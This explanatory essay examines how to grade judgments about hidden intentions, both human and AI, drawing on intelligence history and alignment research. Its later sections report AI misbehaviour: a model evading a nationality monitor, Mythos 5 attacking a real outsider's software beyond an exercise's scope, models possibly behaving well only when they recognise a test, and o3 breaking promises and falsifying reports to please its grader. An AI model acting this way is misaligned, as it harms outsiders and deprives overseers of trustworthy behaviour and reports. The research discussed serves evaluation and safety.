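# How to evaluate AI judgments about hidden intentions when the truth may never be known

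## What are these judgments, and why can they not simply be checked?

An intention judgment is a statement, preferably with a probability, about what another agent is trying to achieve. Intelligence services make such judgments about foreign governments, and governments value them highly. Drawing on his experience helping to run American intelligence analysis, Thomas Fingar wrote in *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that understanding why a country cheats on a treaty may matter more than discovering that it does. AI systems have begun to do parts of this work, but their judgments are hard to check. A hospital can compare a model's reading of an X-ray with the biopsy, but no comparable test exists for a foreign leader's plans, or at least none that gives a result while the judgment is still useful.

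In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in writing it. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. It also says Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment, but not to do the analysts' thinking for them. Neither outlet gives the subject of the AI-generated report, so it may not have concerned anyone's intentions.

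The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times story, describes another, more relevant CIA tool, a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It supports the older practice of profiling leaders to predict their behaviour. An analyst who asks the virtual president about new sanctions will get a reply, but may have no way to check whether it matches what the real president thinks.

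In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA Director John Ratcliffe (2026) promised that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", while leaving the choice of direction to people. That is a reasonable policy for tools whose mistakes are discovered, as translation errors usually are once a fluent speaker reads the text. But a wrong judgment about what a government wanted may never be discovered, in which case the person who relied on it can't learn from the mistake.

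AI systems also make these judgments outside espionage. A chatbot asked how to open a locked car has to infer whether the user has lost the keys or wants to steal someone else's car. Developers who suspect that an AI system is deceiving them may ask a second AI system to judge, or build a deception detector that looks for signs of lying in the first system's internal workings.

### Secrets and mysteries

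Some of these questions have an answer that somebody is hiding, and others have no answer yet. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, explained the difference in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. During the Cold War, American intelligence wanted to know how many missiles the Soviet Union had and how far they could fly. Enough satellites could establish those facts. Treverton calls such a question a puzzle, but the more common term in intelligence work is a secret, meaning a fact that someone hides. A mystery is a question nobody can answer yet because the answer depends on things that have not happened, including what other people will do.

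Some intentions are secrets that could be discovered, and others are not yet settled. If a president has signed an order to attack on Tuesday, the order is a secret that a well-placed spy could steal. But if the president is still waiting to see how the neighbours react, there is no decision to discover, and the best possible answer is a probability. A model that puts the chance of an attack at 50% may then have done as well as anyone could.

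It is easy to mistake one sort of question for the other. In Treverton's example, whether Saddam Hussein had chemical or nuclear weapons before the 2003 Iraq war looked like a plain question of fact, and American intelligence treated it as one and got it wrong. Treverton suggests that if analysts had treated it as a mystery, they might have asked whether Saddam feared his neighbours more than the United States, enough to boast of weapons he did not have. Nobody can know whether that would have led them to the right answer, but the question about stockpiles did turn out to involve a question about his motives.

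### What an evaluator may have to work with

Suppose someone wants to grade a model's intention judgments. How hard this is depends on when the answer becomes available, if it ever does.

Judgments about hidden intentions are easy to grade when the experimenter planted the intention. For example, the experimenter tells an actor, or another model, to pursue a particular goal, then asks the model under test to work out what the goal is. But skill at spotting planted goals may not carry over to a real government with real reasons to hide its intentions.

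In other cases, people learn the answer late, from an archive, a defector or a memoir. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, War on the Rocks' *Can Intelligence Tell How Far Putin Will Go?* (2022) described a secluded autocrat's intentions as the "Holy Grail" of intelligence. It warned that the public would probably not learn how American agencies had judged Putin's intentions until the documents came out decades later. A developer deciding whether to release a model this spring cannot wait that long.

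Other intentions show only through behaviour. The troops advance or go home, for example, or the user with the locked car next asks about disabling the alarm. Such behaviour is evidence, sometimes strong, but several intentions can produce it.

Sometimes the answer never arrives. The leader may die without confiding in anyone, keep no papers, or never make up his mind. This case is especially awkward because an evaluator usually cannot tell at the time whether the answer will come late or never.

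### Troops on a border

In an invented case, State A masses troops on its border with State B. An AI model uses satellite pictures, speeches and railway timetables to estimate a 30% probability that State A intends to attack, a 50% probability that it intends to coerce State B (to win concessions by threat, and go home if it gets them) and a 20% probability that it is holding an exercise. Two months later, it is clear whether State A has attacked, but that may not show what it intended when the model made its estimate.

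The trouble is that every one of the three intentions can lead to either outcome.

| What State A intended at first | How an attack can follow | How the troops can go home |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The plan goes ahead | Allies reinforce State B and State A drops the plan |
| Coerce | State B refuses and State A carries out its threat | State B gives way, perhaps in private |
| Exercise | A shooting incident gets out of hand | The exercise ends on schedule |

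The outcome is still evidence of what State A intended. Assume, for illustration, that an attack follows 80% of the time when State A intends one, 30% of the time when it means to coerce and 5% of the time when it is exercising. Starting from the model's own figures, the overall chance of an attack is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 40%. If the attack comes, the probability that State A had intended it from the start rises from 30% to 60% (0.24 divided by 0.40), a large shift that still leaves a 40% chance that it had intended something else. If no attack comes, the probability that State A had intended one falls to 10%. These results also depend on the three assumed rates, which are themselves judgments about how states behave and need checking too.

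Peace is the harder outcome to interpret. Treverton points out that when no terrorist attack happens, prevention may have worked, the country may have been lucky, or the threat may never have been as large as people thought. A warning can also help prevent what it warns of. If State B believes the model and calls up its reserves, and this deters State A, a correct judgment looks like a false alarm.

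Russia's military buildup near Ukraine is a real example. In the spring of 2021, Russia moved large forces to the border, then sent most of the soldiers back to base but left some troops and equipment behind. An evaluator grading predictions that July would have recorded no attack, but could have called the deployment an exercise, a threat or a rehearsal. The forces returned in the autumn. The Intercept (2022) reports that Pentagon analysts then thought the deployment much larger and costlier than a bluff would require. But in mid-November a European diplomat told the Associated Press, "We don't see that there is intention on Putin's part so far," as quoted in OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). The doubt came partly from the Iraq war. According to Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), European intelligence services remembered the dubious case for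 that war and were wary of trusting the Americans again.

The invasion proved the diplomat wrong about what was coming, but not necessarily about what Putin intended in November. Senior American intelligence officials told The Intercept that Putin made his final decision only just before the attack, and one of them thought he was "still keeping his options open" through January. If they are right, he had no settled intention in November. But razomua.media's *The Guardian and the CIA* relays a Guardian report that CIA assessments put the decision in the first half of 2020, in which case the diplomat missed a plan well over a year old. The officials would not say what their evidence was, and The Intercept acknowledges that Putin may have decided earlier than they believed. The two accounts could also both be partly right, since a leader can approve a plan long before committing to carry it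 out. So the invasion, though closely watched and undisputed, has not settled when Putin formed the intention behind it.

Someone can also judge an intention correctly and still be wrong about what happens next. According to the Taipei Times, the CIA and MI6 foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine but wrongly assumed that Russia would win quickly.

### How to score a probability

When the truth is known, the standard measure for grading a stated probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster whose average score is above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%.

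Squaring the difference gives a forecaster the best expected score when she states the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. If she claims certainty instead, it is 0.30, and if she says 50%, it is 0.25. In general, someone who believes p and states q has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. A formula under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score is called a proper scoring rule. The unsquared difference is not a proper scoring rule, because the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for claiming certainty. A developer who trained a model on that score would be training it to exaggerate.

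A good average score can reflect two different qualities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Imagine ten border crises, three of which end in attack. A forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help distinguish the dangerous crises from the others. Her Brier score is 0.21. A colleague who gives 60% to the three that end in attack and 10% to the other seven discriminates perfectly. He is badly calibrated, because his 60% events always happen and his 10% events never do, yet his score is better, at 0.055. Neither quality can be measured from a single case, so forecasting researchers collect long records of questions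 whose outcomes are known.

Intention judgments fit badly into this scheme, because a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only about the thing it scores. In the State A example, an evaluator can add up the squared differences for all three possible answers. The model's 30–50–20 split then scores 0.78 if State A intended to attack, 0.38 if it intended to coerce and 0.98 if it was exercising. If State A attacks in the sixth week, after State B has rejected an ultimatum, an evaluator who infers the intention from the attack will record 0.78. But if State A had in fact intended to coerce, the correct score is 0.38.

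More data would not fix this. Suppose a developer asks a model in many crises whether the state intends to attack, and grades each answer by whether an attack follows. With the illustrative rates above, the honest answer for State A is 30%, but 40% would get the best expected score because that is the chance of an attack for any reason. The model would therefore learn to predict attacks, even though its answers would appear to be about intentions.

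Evaluators can work around the missing answer in several ways. They can test a model on cases where the answer is known: theory-of-mind questions (which ask what a character believes or wants), games with hidden roles, experiments with planted goals, and historical cases whose archives have opened. They can examine the procedure that led to a judgment, or use the judgment to make forecasts and check them against later events. They can also score the judgment against those of better-informed peers, search a model's answers for contradictions, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge.

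## Is there always a fact about what someone intended?

A judgment about someone's intention can be graded against the truth only if there is a truth about what they intended. If a leader has signed an order to attack, there is one, even while the order stays secret. But suppose a minister walks out of trade talks. She sincerely says she wanted to pressure the other side. A colleague who has known her for years thinks she wanted to be seen walking out. Perhaps one of them is right and nobody will ever find out which. Or perhaps both descriptions fit everything she did and would have done, and nothing else about her makes either one correct.

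An evaluator has to treat these possibilities differently. When an intention is hidden, better evidence helps, and a judge who guesses wrong has made a mistake. When there is no single fact, no evidence would help, and the mistake lies in marking the judge down for choosing the "wrong" description. (A leader who hasn't made up his mind is a separate case, since he may have a perfectly definite intention next week.)

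### Why behaviour does not settle it

People act on both their goals and their beliefs about how to reach them, so different combinations of goal and belief can explain the same act. A minister who walks out of negotiations may want a better deal and expect the other side to call her back, or she may want no deal and expect them to let her go. The same problem arises when an observer doesn't know how skilled someone is. A father who loses at draughts to his six-year-old daughter may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose.

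Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function R, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The behaviour itself is a policy π, a complete rule for what the agent does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if p(R) = π. If R stands for wanting to win and −R for wanting to lose, then both of these fit a father who loses every time:

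- R, with a planner that always picks the move that serves the goal worst
- −R, with a planner that always picks the move that serves the goal best

Reversing both the goal and the planner always leaves the behaviour unchanged. Any goal can fit the behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces the same behaviour, π, regardless. The father could care only about the harvest in Peru and still make exactly these moves.

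Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any combination that fits the agent can generate the agent's policy, so the program for that combination can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But a few extra lines turn a program for the policy into one for an absurd combination, such as an agent that wants nothing and follows the policy anyway. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as the simplest one possible. Watching the father for longer doesn't rule them out, since the policy already covers everything he would ever do.

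An assumption about how people turn wants into actions does help. Suppose the observer assumes that people mostly choose moves that serve their goals, and that the father plays as well against one opponent as against another. If he then beats his brother, a strong player, lack of skill no longer explains why he lost to his daughter. Without the assumption about serving goals, the new game proves nothing, because someone could insist that he was trying to lose to his brother and failed. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, usually without noticing. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that the assumptions don't come from the behaviour, but it doesn't show that people are wrong to make them.

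In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise a result from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer goals from behaviour. An observer who can design situations and watch the agent in each of them can in principle identify its goal. This requires that the agent pursues the goal optimally and carries it over perfectly to new situations, and that everything relevant is visible. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these strong assumptions.

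Their own experiment gives a small example of the difficulty. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square on a grid, and some grids had a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. It may have wanted the key, or it may have wrongly expected to need it, and the moves fit both explanations. A grid whose instructions ruled out doors might distinguish between them, as long as the model believed the instructions.

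### What would make an answer right?

People predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that the stance predicts its behaviour. On his view, if two sets of beliefs and desires predict a system's behaviour equally well in every situation, there need be no further fact about which set it really has.

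Donald Davidson reached a similar view by thinking about how to interpret a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker believes, wants and means, all at the same time. To begin, the interpreter must assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. More than one overall interpretation may succeed. Davidson compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers.

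Realists such as Jerry Fodor disagree. They hold that a belief or desire is an inner state that represents something and causes behaviour, a little like a sentence in the head. If so, two ministers could act alike in every possible negotiation and still want different things, just as two calculators can give the same answers with different circuits.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, side with Dennett, partly because his view is more liberal about what can count as having a belief. They give the example of someone who gets to the office and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. Many such propositions fit what he says and does, and there may be no deeper truth about which of them he believes. Intentions can be just as imprecise. A president who wants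 to weaken an alliance may never have asked himself whether that means splitting its members or outlasting them.

The two camps disagree only about differences that no behaviour would ever reveal. If two hypotheses about the minister predict different responses to new terms from the other side, both camps can accept that there is a fact about which is true, even if the other side never offers them.

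Realism also suggests looking for intentions inside the system, which is possible with AI. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B, including the model's own position and the goal. They could then compare a move with the map inside the model as well as with the real grid. But goals may not always be represented so clearly. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program can use a tactic often enough for an opponent to learn to expect it, even though no part of the program represents the tactic and each instance simply results from the search for a good move.

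### When is an AI system deceiving someone?

These questions become practical when developers want to test a deception detector, which requires examples that somebody has correctly labelled as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have such examples for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Applying that label requires a judgment about the system's beliefs and goals, so the labels used to test the detector are themselves judgments about intention.

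Much animal behaviour looks like deception without being strategic. A stick insect fools predators by its appearance and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but it does so by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on what she expects her opponent to think. Smith and colleagues, adapting a framework from research on animals, call these levels passive, conditioned and tactical deception, with the opossum and the dog both counting as conditioned. One way to test the dog's classification is to see whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, it probably isn't reasoning about the owner's beliefs.

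AI systems present the same puzzle. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications and another copy of it made the decisions. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned the concealment, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about those applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, given how narrow the training was, but say it would take further investigation to know.

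Role-play makes labelling even harder. MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which would count as dishonest under MASK. But it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked the model to guess the job of whoever would write such a prompt, it very often said an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer. If the model takes the president for a fictional character, it may not be trying to deceive anyone, much like an actor who lies on stage.

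A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a false statement may be an honest mistake rather than a lie. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it identified itself as Qwen. They found it very hard to talk it out of this claim, whereas telling a model to stop role-playing nearly always made it drop the characters from MASK. Asking Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect. They conclude that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was.

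Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find none sufficient. Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false and ignore its motives, but they would still have to establish what it believes and decide whether fiction counts. They could rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A written plan to deceive is easy to label, but they would mislabel as honest any deception the model doesn't write down. A detector tested on those labels might recognise only talk about deceiving.

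Researchers could also train a known belief into a model and then catch it denying that belief. But they would have to check whether the training worked using the same uncertain methods as for any other belief, and checking is harder if the model has also learned to hide the belief. Deception "in the wild", in models doing real tasks, gives researchers actions to study as well as words, but it also has more rival explanations. The remaining option is to hope that a detector built on simple cases will work on strategic ones. It might, but nobody can show that it does without testing it on some strategic cases.

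Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and work out from its actions what it believes. A language model's intentions are harder to identify, partly because observers are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. In ordinary conversation, they also can't compare what the model says with what it does, because it only talks. Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless, and they are more optimistic about studying models that also take actions.

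### Replaying a decision with one belief changed

An experimenter can restart an AI model from the same point as often as she likes with one piece of information changed. If the model acts differently, that information was probably among its reasons. Historians can't rerun the week before an invasion, change one thing a head of state believed about the enemy, and see whether he still gives the order. They compare similar crises instead, but those differ in many other ways too.

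The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used this method after an incident in its own testing. During a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack software maintained by a real person who had no connection to the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's limits in ways that affected outsiders in nine of 43 runs. It had called its targets "personas", which suggested that it might have innocently thought they were simulated and part of the exercise.

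If that was the reason, convincing the model that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a task gets too long for a model to keep in view, a summary replaces the full record. They made such a summary for the moment just before the attack and edited it, with up to 16 edits, to say or imply that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. With the same edits in place, they also asked the model directly whether going ahead would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

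After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

This is strong evidence against the innocent explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. The edits may have changed what the model said when questioned without changing what it assumed while working, just as a prompt can shift Gemini's beliefs in one setting and not in another. Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer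 was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would also have that file. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion should produce some errors in the other direction. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them well.

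Their wider test, with eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, ran into a version of the problem it was meant to solve. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. The newer model could be less willing to attack. But newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so they may only have become better at recognizing when to behave well. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Models that held back also gave different reasons. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. If those reasons are genuine, removing the obstacles would lead Mythos 5 to attack but not Opus 5.

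A second team, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), used training to change a model's beliefs in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it thinks its grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave identically.

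To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and the developer's leadership preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often a model did something when the grader wanted it than when the leadership did. The preferences have to conflict because models otherwise infer the ones they aren't given. In an early trial with only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, decided that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers also didn't state the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might not believe them or might recognise a test.

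The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
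|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues had first tried the method on models with planted goals, and it mostly found those goals. But a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to the model's training, which moved it towards users but started from a model that already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but an evaluator who didn't know the planted goal would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

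A replay is easier to interpret when the behaviour changes than when it doesn't. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on the documents, so its beliefs about the grader must have mattered. When Mythos 5 kept attacking, either the belief didn't matter or the edits didn't change it.

### Which differences can an evaluator grade?

Even a successful replay leaves some questions about motive open. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval so that its developers won't change some other goal it has. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these motives, because both lead the model to follow the grader whenever one is present. The two motives could lead to different behavior once the grader has no power over the model, which is also when a mistake about the model's motives would be most dangerous.

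An AI judge might examine such a model and give a 40% probability that it wants approval for its own sake, 30% that it wants approval to protect another goal, and 30% that it wants what its developers want. The evaluator can add the two approval-seeking probabilities and grade the total. If the model turns out to follow the grader, the judge's 70% earns a Brier score of 0.09. The evaluator should not grade the 40–30 split until someone can observe the model in a situation where the two motives lead to different acts.

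The same applies to governments. "State A will attack unless it wins concessions" and "State A is making a threat that it means to carry out" may predict the same response to anything State B does, even though they sound like rival judgments. Before asking for any probabilities, an evaluator should try to name, for each pair of hypotheses, an observable situation in which the two would lead to different behaviour. If there is none, the evaluator should count them as one answer.

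## How have judgments about intentions fared when the truth came out years later?

Governments sometimes open their files, which lets historians check judgments that nobody could check at the time. Three American cases have unusually full records: Soviet missiles in Cuba, Soviet nuclear aims in the 1970s, and Iraq before the 2003 war. The Cuba and Iraq estimates are famous failures, but in both cases the analysts judged what the other government wanted more accurately than what it was doing.

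### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union rapidly increased its shipments of military supplies to Cuba. On 19 September American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment, the Special National Intelligence Estimate *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (CIA, 1962). It judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's regime from an American attempt to overthrow it. It said Moscow might add light bombers or short-range missiles, but that missiles able to hit American cities would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and were less likely than even a submarine base. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed sites for such missiles in Cuba.

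In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Sherman Kent defended the estimate, which his own office had produced. The drafters had no direct evidence of missiles, so they reasoned from the supplies they could see and from Moscow's caution in earlier crises. Observers in Cuba sent more than a thousand reports in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that might have referred to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September.

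According to Michael Douglas Smith's *The Perils of Analysis* (2007), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared losing Cuba to an American invasion and expected that working missiles would prevent one. Their value against the United States itself was apparently secondary. If so, the estimate was right about why the Soviets were arming Cuba but wrong about how far they would go. Kent's own explanation in 1964 was less accurate about the motive. He speculated that Moscow had sensed American weakness, but Khrushchev actually saw the United States as aggressive.

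Kent argued that the reasoning was sound even though the answer was wrong. He wrote that the drafters missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

Part of this defence is right. Suppose the drafters' words meant a 10% chance of missiles, and that this was correct given what they knew. When the missiles appear, the drafters get a Brier score of 0.81, and a colleague who said 80% gets 0.04. But over many such cases, the drafters would average 0.09 and the colleague 0.58. An evaluator can't tell from a single outcome which of them is the better judge.

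One such colleague was CIA Director John McCone, who told a White House group on 10 August that the Soviets would risk sending the missiles. He kept to that view, but he was on his honeymoon in France when the estimate came out, according to the CIA's documents on the crisis. He was right, but that doesn't settle whether he reasoned well. Smith mentions participants who found his arguments unconvincing and a scholarly study that found no general lesson in his success.

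The rest of Kent's defence is weaker. He took comfort that Americans reacted as strongly as the drafters had expected, but that showed only that the drafters understood Washington, when the question was what Khrushchev believed about it. They assumed he knew how angry Americans were about Castro, and Smith finds no sign in Kent's account that anyone tested this. Blaming the target's mistake could also excuse almost any failed judgment about intentions.

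It isn't clear how badly Khrushchev blundered. He had to withdraw the missiles, but President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Someone who knows about the secret concession may judge Khrushchev's decision, and Kent's defence for not foreseeing it, differently from someone who doesn't.

### Grading after the answer is known

A reviewer who knows about the missiles can pick the eight suggestive reports out of the thousand. Analysts in September lacked that knowledge, and Kent says the full collection contained something to support or refute almost any theory. Knowing the outcome makes the relevant evidence look more obvious than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

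In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to remember their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A historian reviewing someone else's estimate can make a similar mistake about what the evidence seemed to show at the time.

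Reviewers can still disagree about the quality of intelligence work after the truth is known. In his own review, McCone was broadly positive about the agencies' work on Cuba. The president's intelligence advisory board criticized their work in the weeks before the photographs, and one member called McCone's praise a "snow job".

One remedy is to give graders the file as it stood on 19 September and ask what probability it supports, without telling them what happened. This is hard to do with Cuba, because almost any qualified grader knows the story. The story is probably also in a language model's training data, so leaving the outcome out of the prompt isn't enough, whether the model is grading the estimate or trying to write a better one. An evaluator would need an obscure case, or one whose records came out after the model's training ended.

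### Team B and the Soviet Union

By the mid-1970s American agencies could count Soviet missiles fairly well but disagreed about what the missiles were for. In 1976 CIA Director George H. W. Bush approved an experiment in which outsiders reviewed the evidence his analysts had used. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) objected to official estimates that portrayed Soviet leaders as cautious, mainly defensive and concerned above all with deterring an American attack. The panel judged that Soviet leaders wanted global dominance, sought as much nuclear superiority as they could get, and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It also saw a possible threat that might peak between 1980 and 1983.

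Team B's best argument was that the official analysts relied on satellites and listening devices, which show what weapons a country has but not why it wants them. Team B thought the analysts had filled this gap by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans and so also considered nuclear war suicidal. Team B gave more weight to Soviet military writings and Russian history. This was reasonable in principle, although officers in any country write about how to win wars, including wars their leaders hope to avoid.

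The experiment's design favoured one answer. The organisers chose people already known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat, asked whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were *more* ambitious than the official estimates suggested, and gave them twelve weeks. Team B also explained past Soviet caution as a response to an unfavourable balance of power, and held that this caution would fade as the balance improved. On that theory, past caution was not evidence against aggressive aims.

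The Senate Intelligence Committee found in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* that Team B had made some valid criticisms but represented only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to decide whose account of the Soviet Union was correct, and it could hardly have done so without Soviet records.

Better evidence became available after the Cold War, when John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull interviewed former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon. They concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. The Soviet military had prepared seriously to fight such a war, as Team B said, but that doesn't show that it expected to gain by one. They also found that the defence industry had pushed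 through weapons that the armed forces hadn't asked for, so to that extent the buildup wasn't evidence of any strategic aim, offensive or defensive.

Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, compared the declassified estimates with what was known by 2003 and judged that nearly all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong. The official analysts had a mixed record. They underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s, and an internal CIA review in 1989 found that their estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast Moscow would modernise its strategic forces. So by 1976 both groups were overestimating the Soviet threat, Team B by more than the official analysts.

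The argument over Team B has continued. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report, argues that some of the flaws Team B identified still damage American assessments. That may be true, since the official analysts could have wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans even where their conclusions were better than Team B's. One could also defend Team B's warning about the early 1980s by saying that American rearmament prevented the danger, and the Soviet records now open don't rule that out.

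### Iraq's missing weapons

In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. The estimate was mostly about weapons but also included judgments about intent. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) reports that the estimate's drafters believed that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons, and that his main reasons were regional ambition and hostility towards neighbours, especially Iran and Israel. They had low confidence in their ability to say when he would use the weapons they thought he had.

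Analysts knew a good deal about Iraq's past but little about its current plans. They knew it had hidden weapons from United Nations inspectors, and they took further signs of concealment as evidence that it was still hiding them. The National Security Archive notes that American intelligence largely discounted information from Iraq's foreign minister and several of its scientists that there were no such weapons.

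After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, led by Charles Duelfer, searched for the weapons. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of its 2004 report, the group concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its arsenal in 1991. It judged that Saddam's first aim was to end the UN sanctions while preserving the ability to rebuild the weapons afterwards. The CIA's 2006 paper "Misreading Intentions" examined why Iraq had looked guilty. Together, the two accounts describe a series of misunderstandings.

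| What Iraq did | How investigators later explained it | How outsiders read it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly destroyed undeclared weapons, along with the records, in 1991 | Inspections were tougher than it expected, and it wanted to hide its earlier cheating | It still had the missing weapons |
| Released long-hidden documents in 1995, after the head of its weapons programmes defected | It was trying to come clean and to put the blame on the defector | It had been hiding even more than they thought |
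| Stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998 | It believed Washington knew the weapons were gone and wanted an excuse to overthrow Saddam | It was restarting its weapons programmes |

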